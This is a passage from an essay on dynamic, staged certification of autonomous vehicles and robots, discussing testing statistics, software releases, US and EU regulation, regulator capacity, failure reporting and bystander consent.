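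These numbers strongly support transitional testing. If a car fails at 1 in 1,000 ordinary school buses but at 1 in 10 when it also seems to be blocking the bus, 30 staged tests of the second situation have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the fault. But somebody has to suspect that the situation is difficult, and the overseer must still estimate how often it occurs on the road.

Li and colleagues report that their industry panel thought developers should build confidence from layers of evidence, including simulation, scenario tests, data from use, and monitoring, because nobody can list every situation in advance. This seems right, as long as the layers don't all miss the same situations. For example, if nobody thought of floods, neither the simulator nor the test track will include them.

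### When a release resets the count

All these calculations assume that the machine stays the same. After a software release, the earlier encounters are evidence about a version that is no longer in use. If a company issues a release every six weeks and has 3,000 encounters a week, each version gets 18,000 encounters. If the count restarted with each release, even a perfect record could not support a rate better than 1 in 6,000, however many years the company operated.

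Resetting the count for every release would be too strict, since correcting the spelling on a robot's screen shouldn't erase its record with pedestrians. The overseer has to decide whether the new version is similar enough to the old one for the record to still count, which is again the problem of nearby contexts.

Engineers can replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions of a system and look at the cases where their decisions differ. If the versions disagree in 12 of 18,000 encounters, people can examine all 12. But once the new version brakes where the old one didn't, the recording no longer shows how other people would have reacted.

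Or the company might argue that a release can't affect a certain behaviour because nobody edited that part of the software. A list of edited files doesn't show that the parts are independent, so after the school bus failures, an overseer should ask for evidence that they are.

The company can also install the release on a few vehicles first. With one car in 20 running it, the new version would meet 150 school buses a week. If it failed at 1 in 50 of them, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first week. If it failed at 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 14 per cent. A gradual rollout therefore catches frequent failures quickly but is much less likely to catch rare ones.

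### What the law does now

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve a model or a software release in advance. If a safety defect is found later, the manufacturer has to recall and fix the vehicles. Waymo, for example, didn't have to seek approval for its next release after its school bus recall. State permits come closer to dynamic certification, because a state can suspend them, as California did with Cruise's.

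The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against legal requirements, before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, these modifications include changes that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and changes to the system's intended purpose.

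As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as a substantial modification if the provider worked them out in advance and the original assessment covered them. This resembles checking the whole range within which a home robot may adjust its settings. The exception makes sense for changes that people can describe beforehand, but it can't cover changes that nobody foresaw.

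The AI Act also requires a plan for monitoring a high-risk system after sale. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

The Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their designs change significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early and call every later change minor.

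The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, including ones on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents. Those must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this should spare manufacturers from having the same safety component assessed twice.

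A pavement delivery robot would probably count as machinery. Driverless cars are mostly outside this law because the EU approves motor vehicles under separate rules. Home robots are harder to classify because some household appliances are also exempt.

The machinery law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its own definition of a substantial modification excludes anything the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A planned software release would therefore fall outside the definition even if it made the robot more dangerous. The definition seems aimed mainly at people who alter a machine after buying it. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 43 of the AI Act, so the gap may remain after 2028.

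The law deals with planned changes mostly at the start. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and neither it nor its operators may make changes to its settings or rules that could be hazardous. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the machinery that needs an independent assessment includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It isn't clear what "self-evolving" covers. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks it includes a model that never learns again after sale, because the model evolved during training. That reading would bring Intertek more work, and the law's references to a machine's "learning phase" and "intended evolution" fit continued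 learning better. If Intertek is wrong, a model that has stopped learning but decides when a robot must stop might not need independent assessment under this heading, even though engineers may understand it no better than one that keeps learning.

In the lobbying paper *Joint Industry Position*, manufacturers asked the Commission to delay the assessment rules for these AI systems by at least 24 months. The Omnibus's changes to the machinery law don't include such a delay.

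The three systems treat a planned software release quite differently:

| Law | Check before use | After a planned release |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | No approval needed, and a recall if a safety defect emerges |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment | A new assessment if the change is substantial, unless the first one covered it |
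| EU machinery law | Independent assessment for some self-learning safety components | Not a "substantial modification", but the original risk assessment should cover foreseeable hazards |

All three laws handle changes to the machine better than changes around it. If someone moves the furniture or pedestrians grow bolder, nobody has modified the machine, so only monitoring would reveal any resulting problem. Under dynamic certification, the overseer could then withdraw approval for the affected use.

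### Capacity, data and consent

Dynamic certification would create a lot of work. A company that operates in 40 towns, with three uses in each and eight releases a year, could need 960 decisions annually, almost four every working day. Bakirtzis and colleagues reply that overseers can concentrate on the behaviour that leads to harm instead of examining everything. Overseers could also group towns that match on the relevant measurements. This would reduce the number of decisions, but each one would still require people who understand the evidence. Bakirtzis and colleagues admit that they assume regulators can recognise and enforce good behaviour, and that the standards regulators have to apply may be too imprecise. Li and colleagues' panel found that companies may be unsure what evidence will be accepted and what duties they have after deployment.

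An overworked regulator might approve whatever companies submit. To guard against this, permissions could expire unless the regulator renews them, so that delays cost the company money instead of exposing the public to risk. Companies would reasonably object to losing a safe service because of a backlog, but they could plan for delays or pay fees towards more regulatory staff.

Most of the evidence would come from the companies, and each would know that reporting failures could shrink its permission. Even an honest company misses some. If a failure has a probability *q* of reaching the overseer, *n* encounters with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above about

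3/(*qn*)

If one failure in three gets reported, 3,000 apparently clean encounters support an upper limit of 3 failures per 1,000 encounters rather than 1 per 1,000. Independent records, such as those from Austin's school bus cameras, help estimate *q*.

Europe's machinery law will require the control systems of self-learning machines to be able to log safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year. Manufacturers will also have to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. But these records are only for showing that the machine complies when an authority makes a reasoned request. An injured pedestrian couldn't use this provision to see them, and a year is a short time to keep data on a change as slow as the woman's loss of the ability to consent meaningfully.

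The hardest objection to approving a robot in stages is that a pedestrian near a delivery robot during confirmatory testing may not have agreed to the test or have anything to gain from it, whereas patients in a drug trial agree to take part and may benefit from the drug. The usual reply is that every new machine has to be used around the public at some point, and one-off approval exposes more people at once without calling it a test. This is a good reason to prefer staged approval to one-off approval, but it doesn't show that any particular town has to accept the robot.

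It also leaves open who is exposed to the system first. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest that a drone might start in rural areas in daylight and move on to denser areas or night flights if all goes well. This puts fewer people at risk, but rural residents would bear the early risk for a service that may mostly benefit cities. They should at least have a say through their local council, and the company should have to compensate anyone the drone injures.

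The Omnibus lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in machinery under a plan that the company and an authority agree on. The AI Act's conditions for such tests include participants' informed consent. A volunteer who receives a parcel from a delivery robot can consent, but it's hard to see how everyone the robot passes on the pavement could.

Bakirtzis and colleagues propose using models to predict failures, then looking for those failures in controlled tests before the public meets the robot. They reject simply releasing robots and seeing what happens, calling "deploy and monitor" a "recipe for repeated failures and harmful incidents". They concede that the methods for doing this predictive work well don't fully exist yet, and that without them dynamic certification could become a checklist that repeats the same mistake. Their examples are an imaginary delivery robot and a drone that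 moves in a simple grid, so neither shows that a regulator could make the process work.

As a safeguard, the overseer can write down, before each release or extension, which results would stop it. For example, a single drive past a school bus's extended stop arm could be enough to suspend a driverless car's operation near school buses until engineers found the cause. Waymo decided to send out a fix more than five weeks after the first event it traced to its faulty release.
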